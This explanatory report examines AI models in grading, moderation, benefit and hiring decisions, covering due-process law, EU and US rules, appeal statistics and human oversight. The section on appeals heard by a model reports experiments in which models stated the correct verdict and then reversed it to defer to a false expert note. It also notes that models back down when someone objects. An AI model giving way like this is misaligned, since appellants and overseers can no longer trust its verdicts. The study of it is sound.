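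The reply is that hardly anyone gets the process Huang describes. When a moderator removes a post after 20 seconds, the user has taken no part in the decision. If another moderator would have left the post up, the outcome depended on who was working that day, and it's hard to see why the user should accept that as legitimate. Eric Posner similarly says that exam grades would be more legitimate with less human error.

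This reply works well for easy cases, where a model can be more consistent than people and more often right. It is weaker when the rule is vague. A model that always treats grammar software as "unauthorized assistance" is consistent, but it enforces a policy that the university never adopted. The university could make such cases easy by deciding the question itself and publishing the answer.

Some cases will remain close whatever the rules say. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner said that a human should "flip the coin so we can argue about it" in those cases, partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. Judges' reasons can also be misleading, as the war-crimes appeal shows, but the public has some influence over judges through the system of courts and appointments.

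Posner and Huang both suggest using disagreement between people and models to find cases that need more attention. A professor could take a second look at any exam that the model grades very differently, and a platform could treat a post as a hard case if a moderator and a model reach different verdicts. This works only if the person decides before seeing the model's answer. It also misses errors that the person and the model share. In an earlier run of the accident experiment, GPT-4o wrongly chose Nebraska law in 21 South Dakota cases, and in 12 of them it made the same mistake about the driver's home as the judges.

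## What does fair procedure require when a model is involved?

A correct decision can still be unfair if the person never saw the evidence or had no chance to answer it. When an institution punishes someone or takes away a benefit, courts and ombuds services generally expect it to provide notice of the charge, access to the evidence, a chance to answer, an impartial decider, reasons and some form of review. Judges worked out these requirements with human officials in mind, and using a model makes all of them harder to meet.

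### How a model strains each requirement

A notice has to describe the charge in enough detail for the person to reply. "Your essay scored 84%" doesn't do that, because it doesn't allege anything the student did, such as using ChatGPT, that they could admit or deny. Whether the notice should also mention the software depends on what the software did. If a model flagged a payslip and a caseworker then checked it, the claimant mainly needs to see the payslip. If the score is itself the evidence, the notice should also identify the detector and its settings.

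Access to the evidence normally includes a chance to test it. At a hearing, a student can ask a lecturer why an essay seemed unlike their other work, and the answer may be weak. The student can't question a detector score this way, and the vendor's engineers aren't at the hearing. The student can only check how accurate the detector is, for example by asking the university to run it on essays they wrote under supervision. If it flags those too, the score is weak evidence.

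A panel can question a language model, but the replies are newly generated text, not a record of how it reached its verdict. Models also tend to back down when someone objects, so a retraction under questioning is poor evidence that the verdict was wrong.

Fair procedure requires that people can respond before a finding is made and that their response reaches the decider. The program that reviewed contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs read only the first 10,000 characters of each document. If a benefit agency used a similar limit, a claimant's letter on page 30 of a file would have no effect, and the claimant and the agency might not notice.

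A model has no personal ties to the department and no grudge against the student, so in one sense it is more impartial than a lecturer. But the institution that makes the accusation usually writes the prompt. When an agency uses a prompt that the accused person never sees, it does something similar to privately instructing a judge before a hearing, which neither side in a court case is allowed to do. Agencies worry that publishing their prompts would help fraudsters, but they could still show them to the appeal body.

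Reasons let the person judged check the rule and the facts, and they give an appeal something to examine. A model's rationale can serve both purposes even if it didn't produce the verdict, provided the institution adopts it as its own and drops the finding if the reasons turn out to be false. But the rationale can't show that anyone thought the case through. Running the same model again doesn't provide an independent review.

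### One accusation under the US Constitution

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the state stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. Courts have since weighed three factors from that case: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost.

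Suppose a state agency has a language model read an unemployment claimant's file, and the model concludes that she deliberately hid two weeks' wages. The agency wants to record fraud, stop her payments and demand repayment plus a penalty. She asks to speak to an official first.

Her private interest is strong because the payments replace wages she has just lost and the finding would label her dishonest. Eldridge faced no such accusation, and he could collect back payments if he won.

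The second factor depends on how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors an added safeguard would catch. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 such findings a year, a careful audit shows that 200 are wrong, and a phone interview before each finding would catch 120 of those. The value of a hearing also depends on the kind of question being decided. The Court thought that a hearing would add little in Eldridge's case, which turned mostly on written medical reports, but deciding whether someone meant to hide wages often depends on whether her explanation is believable.

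The third factor is the government's interest in recovering money and saving staff time. If an interview costs $40, 1,000 interviews cost $40,000. If they prevent 120 wrong findings, that is about $333 per error prevented, which seems well worth it when each wrong finding could cost a claimant thousands of dollars. If only 10 findings in 1,000 were wrong and interviews caught six, the cost would be nearly $6,700 per error prevented, and a court might accept a hearing afterwards instead. Courts don't calculate this so literally, but a more accurate model weakens the claimant's case for speaking to a person first.

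Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation as Due Process* that an agency can't do this weighing if it has never measured its errors. They conclude that using an untested AI system to decide benefits probably violates due process, though US courts haven't established this as a general rule. The test also looks at typical cases, so a low average error rate could hide a high one among, say, people with irregular pay.

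The federal litigation over MiDAS, Michigan's fraud system, shows how hard it is to win such a case. The court refused to let the claimants sue as a class because their circumstances varied, which left four plaintiffs. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the officials were immune because they hadn't violated clearly established law. The four had received notices and could have had a hearing, and months or years passed before the state took anything from them. Ho and colleagues object that the court decided the case on the wording of the notices and hardly examined how the agency had designed and supervised the system. Claimants did better in the state courts, where Michigan's Supreme Court let them seek damages under the state constitution.

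### Private institutions and state laws

The due process clauses bind public bodies, so a state university has to meet them when it expels a student, but a private one like Adelphi does not. Newby won because New York courts can check whether a private university followed its own rules and acted rationally. In other states, students at private universities typically sue for breach of contract.

Platform users have even less protection, because the company writes the terms of service and usually reserves the right to close accounts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court also described a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression protected by the First Amendment, so a state that required platforms to hold hearings could expect a legal challenge. Private employers can generally reject an applicant without giving a reason, as long as they don't discriminate unlawfully.

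Rules in Colorado and California that take effect on January 1, 2027 will apply to some private institutions. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly replaced the state's first AI law, a 2024 act that never took effect, with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits when software materially influences them.

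An organization that uses such software must give notice, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the outcome, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

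That is a demanding definition of human review, but the act has large gaps. It doesn't cover content moderation or fraud-prevention technology, so it may not apply to a system like MiDAS. It lets people correct data but not "opinions, predictions, scores", so a student couldn't use this right to challenge a detector score. The act also exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. An official who pastes a case into ChatGPT arguably intends it for the decision, but the wording is open to dispute.

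It is also unclear when anyone will enforce the act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lets only the attorney general bring a case and, until 2030, requires the attorney general to first give the organization 60 days to fix the problem if a fix is possible. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for a firmer promise covering at least a year after the final rules appear.

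Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side in April 2026. The state agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). xAI has 28 days after the state's formal rulemaking to file the request. The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot because the new act drops the duties xAI mainly attacked, which were to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new act's duties start in January, but the state may not begin enforcing them until later.

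California's rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses above a certain size, and only when software replaces a human decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business avoids the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. There is an exception for software that only assesses ability for admission or hiring, if it works for that purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

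### Europe's rule on automated decisions

The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, applies to both public and private bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

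The word "solely" seems to let an organization avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

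The same reasoning might apply to a university whose exam board nearly always follows a detector's score. The score could then count as the decision, even though the board signs the letter. If the board also reads drafts and questions the student, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the judgment, summarized in the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't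 enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

A language model's rationale might not meet this standard, because it may not reflect what the model did with the data. But the court also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. An institution can find this out by rerunning the case with a different payslip, or without the caseworker's note. Since the model's answers vary between runs, the institution would need to run each version many times.

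Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments were also wary. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments settled their negotiating position on the package in October, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own. The current Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree.

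### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on uses that it classes as high-risk.

| Area | High-risk uses | Unclear or outside |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admissions, assessing learning, watching for cheating during tests | Running a detector on a take-home essay |
| Employment | Filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal | Scheduling interviews |
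| Public benefits | Assessing eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | A score that only picks claims for investigation |
| Credit | Assessing whether a person is creditworthy | Detecting financial fraud, which the Act exempts |

The fraud exemption is part of the entry on credit, so it helps a bank that looks for suspicious transactions. The entry on public benefits has no such exemption, so an agency that uses a model to decide whether to reclaim money would seem to fall under that entry even if the agency calls the purpose fraud detection.

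Under the EU AI Act, an organization that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. Article 26(11) also requires the organization to tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, someone whom such a decision significantly harms can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

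Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026. The postponed duties now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems like those in the table and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

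A refused applicant who wants an explanation now would do better to rely on the GDPR than on the right to one in Article 86 of the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new schedule as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the classification of high-risk systems and the duty to inform people. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it arguably applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027.

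### Reasons and complaints on platforms

The EU regulates content moderation through the Digital Services Act rather than as a high-risk use under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act goes much further than anything in US law. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or hides a post or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must tell the user why. The explanation must include the facts, the rule the user broke, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how to challenge the decision.

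Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be made solely by automated means. The smallest companies are exempt from this article. The first decision can be fully automatic, so the Act guarantees human involvement only to users who complain. It doesn't specify how long staff must spend on a case or what they must look at. Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent certified body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

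Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. A single figure for all content would have the same weakness as Meta's global averages.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Organizations may now make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, as long as they tell the person, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health, ethnicity and religion. The change therefore makes it easier for an employer to automate résumé screening but does little for an agency that assesses disability claims.

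The Act defines a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful involvement" in it. This should stop an organization from relying on a clerk who only clicks "approve", but courts and the regulator still have to decide how much involvement is meaningful.

### What AI developers require of customers

Customers who use a company's model accept its usage policy. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including education, employment, insurance and essential government services. Google's policy forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights without human supervision, in areas such as employment and social welfare. Anthropic's 2025 policy lists high-risk uses, including résumé screening and admissions testing. When these uses affect consumers directly, a qualified professional must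 review the output before it becomes final, and the customer must disclose that AI was involved.

These policies are agreements between the developer and its customer, so a rejected applicant can't enforce them. The developer could cut the customer off, but it would first have to find out what the customer was doing. The policies also give little detail on how thorough a review must be. The Purdue coordinator, who spent an average of 12 seconds per application, probably satisfied a requirement for human review. Models that anyone can download often come with looser terms or none.

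### Does a person have to decide?

Most of these rules assume that a person should make the decision or at least be available afterwards. One reason is that fair procedure has purposes besides accuracy. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in the 1970s that the Supreme Court's test neglects dignity and trust. A fraud finding condemns someone, and on this view that person deserves an answer from somebody who can understand their explanation and take responsibility for rejecting it. Another reason is that an official can notice when a rule doesn't fit the case and ask permission to depart from it.

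The main reply is that a right to a human helps little if no human is available. In Missouri, people lost food benefits for not completing an interview that the understaffed agency had made almost impossible to get. One office had a line out the door and a wait of over two hours. A federal court ordered the state to improve and monitored its progress. Ho and colleagues compare this with Michigan, which automated its decisions and also ran into due process problems. Federal rules already require civil servants to decide unemployment and food benefit claims, but they are so unclear about how much software may do that states have to guess.

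Ho and colleagues want agencies to test a system's error rates both before they adopt it and while they use it, with more testing when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge the objection that agencies rarely test the people the software would replace. State unemployment call centers, for example, don't check their accuracy the way the US tax agency checks its phone lines. If only machines have to pass a test, agencies may keep a bad manual process because nobody has measured it. Ho and colleagues would therefore exempt small pilots and let agencies measure their staff and the software at the same time. Testing both on the same cases seems fairest.

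California's exception for hiring software partly reflects this view, since an employer needn't offer a human appeal if its tool works and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. In practice, the employer will usually be the first to judge whether the tool meets those conditions. Studies of bias in résumé screening disagree considerably, so a rejected applicant has good reason to want someone else to check.

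Testing also needs cases with known answers. These exist for questions like whether a claimant's income is under the limit, so a well-tested system that people can challenge seems good enough there, and may be better than an overworked caseworker. They usually don't exist for whether she meant to deceive, so comparing accuracy can't settle whether a person or a model should decide that. The case for a person is that the claimant can explain herself to someone who can ask follow-up questions, change their mind for a good reason, and answer for the finding if it was wrong. Current models don't do this reliably, since they may change a verdict merely because somebody objected.

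An agency can meet both concerns by letting software approve claims but requiring a person to make any refusal or accusation. If a model approves 800 of 1,000 claims, staff have 200 left to review. This arrangement doesn't protect everyone, because a mistaken approval can later lead to a demand for repayment. The person who received the money then needs the same hearing as someone the agency accused at the start.

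## Do appeals and human review correct the errors?

Institutions that use software to flag people usually offer two safeguards, a check by an employee before the verdict takes effect and an appeal afterwards. Most published figures on appeals come from online platforms, and the best evidence on human checking comes from experiments.

### What the appeal figures cover

In about two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the complaint systems that EU law requires platforms to run, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

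One of the independent bodies that also hear such disputes covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. About 12,400 fell within its remit. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* breaks down the cases in which it could examine the content:

| What the user disputed | Cases examined | Share in which the center overturned the platform |
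|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up a post that someone had reported | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | About 2,900 | 59% |

The overall 59% is a poor measure of how often platforms punish people wrongly, because in about four in five of the reversals the platform had been too lenient and left a post up. The 52% figure in the Commission's press release covers all types of dispute at several independent bodies in the first half of 2025.

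The center could examine the content in only 28% of the cases it decided. The other 72% were default rulings for the user, which the center may issue if the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days. Default rulings were most common in disputes over suspended accounts, where more than 5,000 cases were eligible. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 such disputes about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. The 35% may be unrepresentative because it covers only the suspensions for which a platform produced evidence.

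A default ruling doesn't establish whether the platform was wrong, and it may not restore the account. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions aren't binding, and platforms rarely report whether they carry them out. Three organizations that work against hate speech obtained more than 1,000 decisions, and the center knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. The center also doesn't take disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so it can't help some of the users who face the most serious accusations.

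An overturn rate depends on which appeals the publisher counts. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reported approving 3,488 user appeals, or 42%, in the second half of 2025. Excluding the 865 duplicate appeals raises the share to 47%.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the review reverses. People choose whether to appeal, and those who did nothing wrong have more reason to, so a platform that reverses 30% of contested decisions hasn't necessarily got 30% of all its decisions wrong.

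Suppose a platform imposes 100,000 sanctions, of which 5,000 are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly sanctioned users appeal and 10% of the others do, the platform receives 2,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. Reviewers who make no mistakes will reverse 2,000 of these 11,500 sanctions, or 17%. This reversal rate is more than three times the 5% error rate, yet 3,000 wrong sanctions still stand because nobody appealed them.

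The table compares this system with two worse ones that start from the same 100,000 sanctions. In one, the appeal form is so hard to find that only 10% of wrongly sanctioned users and 0.5% of rightly sanctioned users appeal. In the other, the form is easy to find, but hasty reviewers fix only 60% of the errors they see and reverse 5% of the correct sanctions.

| | Easy form, perfect review | Hidden form, perfect review | Easy form, hasty review |
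|---|---|---|---|
| Justified appeals | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Unjustified appeals | 9,500 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Sanctions reversed | 2,000 | 500 | 1,675 |
| Overturn rate | 17% | 51% | 15% |
| Wrong sanctions that stand | 3,000 | 4,500 | 3,800 |

The platform with the hidden form has by far the highest overturn rate and leaves the most errors uncorrected. A low rate isn't reassuring either, since the hasty reviewers have the lowest rate partly because they reject 800 justified appeals. As with refusals, measuring the error rate requires a random sample of all decisions.

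Debt cases in Los Angeles show how many errors can remain when hardly anyone objects. Only 6% of the people whom debt collectors sue in the county's Superior Court respond. When someone doesn't respond, the collector can ask for a default judgment, which the court grants if the paperwork meets the legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted one. The collector should have lost outright in 4% of them, for example because it had sued too late, and the court should have awarded less money in 10%. The researchers estimate that the court may issue over a thousand mistaken judgments a year.

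People had reviewed all these cases. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each one and must check more than a dozen requirements. The court rejected none of a random sample of more than 90 requests on the grounds the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled for the first time on a permanent ban rather than a single post. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on the images only because she complained to employees she knew. The Board upheld the ban.

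Meta referred this case itself and the banned user made no submission, so the case didn't test an ordinary appeal. Most of the Board's evidence about appeals came from over 750 public comments. Many people wrote that Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted, and some that it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board describes these accounts as anecdotal, and people who are satisfied with an appeal rarely write in. It nevertheless thought the concerns serious enough to set out five principles for all platforms:

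1. Publish clear and complete rules on what leads to a permanent ban.
2. Give banned users detailed reasons, including the part that automation or a government request played.
3. Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
4. Offer effective and fair appeals, in which users can give written reasons and borderline cases get priority for human review.
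5. Publish detailed figures on banned accounts.

Meta's rules show why the Board included the first principle. One of its web pages said users could be barred from posting for 30 days after five strikes, and another said after ten. The Board also objected to the lack of intermediate penalties on Instagram. Meta had restricted this account ten times, but each time it only stopped the user from broadcasting live. The Board suggested a temporary read-only mode, in which a user could see the account but not post.

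The Board mainly argued that a company can't expect a different result from an appeal that repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. It didn't object to using AI in appeals, and thought AI could make reviews more thorough if it considered what users wrote.

These principles don't bind Meta. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, by Board member McConnell, explains that the Board also can't yet take cases from banned users. The figures the Board wants platforms to publish don't include how many bans they reverse. Members of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, had asked for reversal rates and figures on AI errors. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, by Skeadas, Ferentinos and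 colleagues, also recommended that a person review every permanent ban of an established account before it takes effect.

### Do people catch a model's mistakes?

A human reviewer is only a safeguard if they sometimes disagree with the model. Automation bias makes this less likely.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, choosing three of five candidates to interview in each round. The researchers had matched the main candidates' qualifications and used names and memberships to suggest their race. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favored one racial group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

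Each person who used a recommendation to choose between two equally good candidates acted reasonably but still passed on the bias. Nobody could have noticed it from a single round. An employer would have to compare outcomes across many vacancies to detect it.

Training doesn't reliably prevent people from accepting a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. For one of the two groups, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors in that group scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the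 course helped.

Reviewers may also agree with each other because they have all seen the same flags. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-made video ads in which a model had flagged possible faults. They accepted 75% of its findings about how the product looked. When people labeled ads without seeing the flags, their labels supported only 46% of the model's findings. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes as faulty than a colleague when the flags were hidden, but came close to the other reviewers' rate when the flags were visible. If two caseworkers approve a model's fraud flag, their approvals may not be independent.

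### What made reviewers catch errors

Reviewers did better when they could check the model's evidence quickly. Worledge and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that went through debt cases averaging 55 pages and recommended whether each legal requirement was met. The assistant first had to find relevant quotations or tables, and software confirmed that they appeared in the file. Reviewers could then open the page and see the passage highlighted.

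The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. When determining the date of the last payment, students alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. Students followed some of its wrong recommendations and made errors they would probably have avoided without it, but they caught most of its mistakes.

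These are good results for human review, but the conditions were favorable. Students had ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys take about four. The assistant was also more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so following it was usually the right choice. Most of the work was finding a fact and comparing it with a rule, and a quotation helps less if the dispute is about whether somebody lied.

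Showing reviewers arguments for more than one answer can also help. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people in Germany looked for illegal posts in a simulated feed and chose which law each one broke. One group saw a model's recommendation with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with no answer selected. When the model was wrong, 46% of the first group chose the right law, compared with 74% of the second, even though the arguments the second group saw favored the same wrong answer. When the model was right, the groups did about equally well (87% and 82%), but the second group typically took about 30 seconds longer.

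Sekwenz and colleagues also found that plausible mistakes misled people most. Participants noticed more easily when the model named an irrelevant law than when it confused two similar offenses. In a benefit case, a model might correctly find an overpayment but wrongly call it deliberate. A caseworker who confirms the amount may then accept the accusation too.

Earlier evidence on this approach is less encouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people who saw evidence on both sides didn't reason markedly differently from other participants. Only 63% looked at both sides in every round. The arguments in the later study also didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports.

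Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the summary of earlier experiments in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). It also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, but can otherwise increase it. A highlighted passage in a debt file would therefore probably help a reviewer more than a fluent paragraph on why an essay seems suspicious, which is harder to check.

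Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, found that those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an AI error accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. The researchers didn't assign people to be skeptical, so other differences between participants may explain part of this.

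Some agencies may discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with a tool by requiring written reasons only when they do. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that applies legal rules and advises welfare caseworkers. A participant in the research worried that caseworkers might have to justify any departure from its advice in writing to quality-control staff. If so, an agency could remove the incentive to agree by requiring a short reason for every decision, including those that follow the tool.

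### Appeals heard by a model

Institutions could also let a model hear appeals, which would be quick and cheap. But it would share the errors of the model that made the first decision, and it might defer to that decision merely because it came first.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false claim of expert review would change models' verdicts. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether AI agents had completed computer tasks, such as moving a database, and could inspect the results themselves. The models then judged the same work again with an added note claiming that an expert had already reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The false note overturned up to 40% of a model's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

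In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the model investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then ruled the other way to agree with the note. These models gave way more often in longer investigations, though difficult tasks might explain both the length and the reversals. On four of the five sets of tasks, a note that the work had failed caused more errors than a note that it had succeeded, which is worrying for someone appealing a finding of guilt.

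The researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to ignore earlier verdicts and reach its own conclusion from the evidence. This cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of the model's own wrong verdicts that a correct note fixed, from 30% to 12%.

Whether the instruction helps depends on whether the model or the original decision is usually right. Suppose a model hearing appeals would disagree with the original decision in 1,000 cases, and its own reading is correct in 700 of them. Without the instruction, seeing the original decision leads the model to abandon 126 correct verdicts and fix 90 wrong ones. With the instruction, it abandons 35 and fixes 36, so it ends up right in 37 more cases. If its own reading were correct in only 500 of the 1,000, the instruction would make it right in 25 fewer. These figures assume that rates from computer tasks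 would carry over to appeals, which nobody has shown.

The original finding can sway a model used for appeals, and the appellant's objections can push it in the other direction. An institution could measure both effects before adopting a model by running old cases with the original finding included, removed and reversed, and then with the appellant's arguments written once calmly and once forcefully. If the verdicts change even though the evidence is the same, the model isn't ready for this use.

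A model seems better suited to spotting new information in an appeal. If a claimant sends the missing payslip, a model could match it to the file and recommend restoring the payments that day. A person would handle the rest, as with first decisions.

### An appeal that can correct mistakes

An appeal works best if the person can see the evidence, a new reviewer decides by a fixed date, no penalty applies before the decision, and the institution uses what it learns to correct other cases.

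Disclosure has to come before an appeal, because someone who doesn't know which post or payslip caused the problem can only deny everything. The outside reviewer also needs the evidence, or the result is another default ruling. The Oversight Board wants banned users to keep access to the reasons and the appeal form, since a platform may otherwise lock them out of the page where they could appeal.

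An appeal should go to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision and has the power to reverse it. Ideally, the reviewer would read the file and the appellant's account and write down a provisional view before seeing the model's verdict or the earlier finding. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, so an institution with few staff might reserve it for accusations of dishonesty and permanent bans.

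Deadlines matter because a late reversal may not repair the harm. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute. A photographer in Czechia complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, and Meta restored it in March 2026. That delay was probably tolerable for one photo, but a similar delay in restoring an account could ruin a business that depends on it.

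Suspending a penalty during an appeal also costs more the longer the appeal takes. Suppose 1,000 benefit claimants appeal, each receives $300 a week, and 700 of them eventually lose. If the agency keeps paying until it decides, those 700 receive $840,000 they weren't entitled to when decisions take four weeks, and $2.52 million when they take 12. Much of that money may be hard to recover.

Sometimes a penalty can't wait for a review. The journalist with the bullseye over her face, for example, needed Meta to act at once. Skeadas and colleagues suggest temporary restrictions while a case is under review, weighed against the risks to everyone involved. They would limit full protections to established accounts run by people, because one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second and couldn't reasonably expect a hearing for each.

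When an appeal succeeds, the institution should also undo the consequences of the mistake. A Romanian user lost a TikTok account over a post that the center found wasn't hate speech. The center told TikTok to restore the post and remove the strike, and TikTok did both. If the strike had stayed, it would have counted toward the next ban.

Successful appeals can also help people who never appealed. In the example with 5,000 wrong sanctions, suppose a quarter of them, 1,250, came from one harmless image that staff had mistakenly added to a bank of banned pictures. If 40% of those users appeal, reviewers will see 500 cases with the same cause. The platform can then remove the image from the bank, find the other 750 users and restore their accounts. This would reduce the wrong sanctions that stand from 3,000 to 2,250. To do this, the platform has to record why each sanction was wrong and look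 for patterns in those records.

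## How should a model report its uncertainty?

Reviewers can't recheck every case, so it would help them to know which verdicts are most likely to be wrong. Many systems attach a number to each verdict, such as "95% likely fraud". The number is useful only if somebody has checked how often cases scored at 95% turn out to be fraud.

### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches outcomes at every level, so about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% should turn out to be violations. Checking this requires cases with known outcomes. An agency could get them, for example, by having a model score 200 benefit claims and then investigating all of them.

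| Model's probability of fraud | Claims | Actually fraud | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 25 points |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 10 points |
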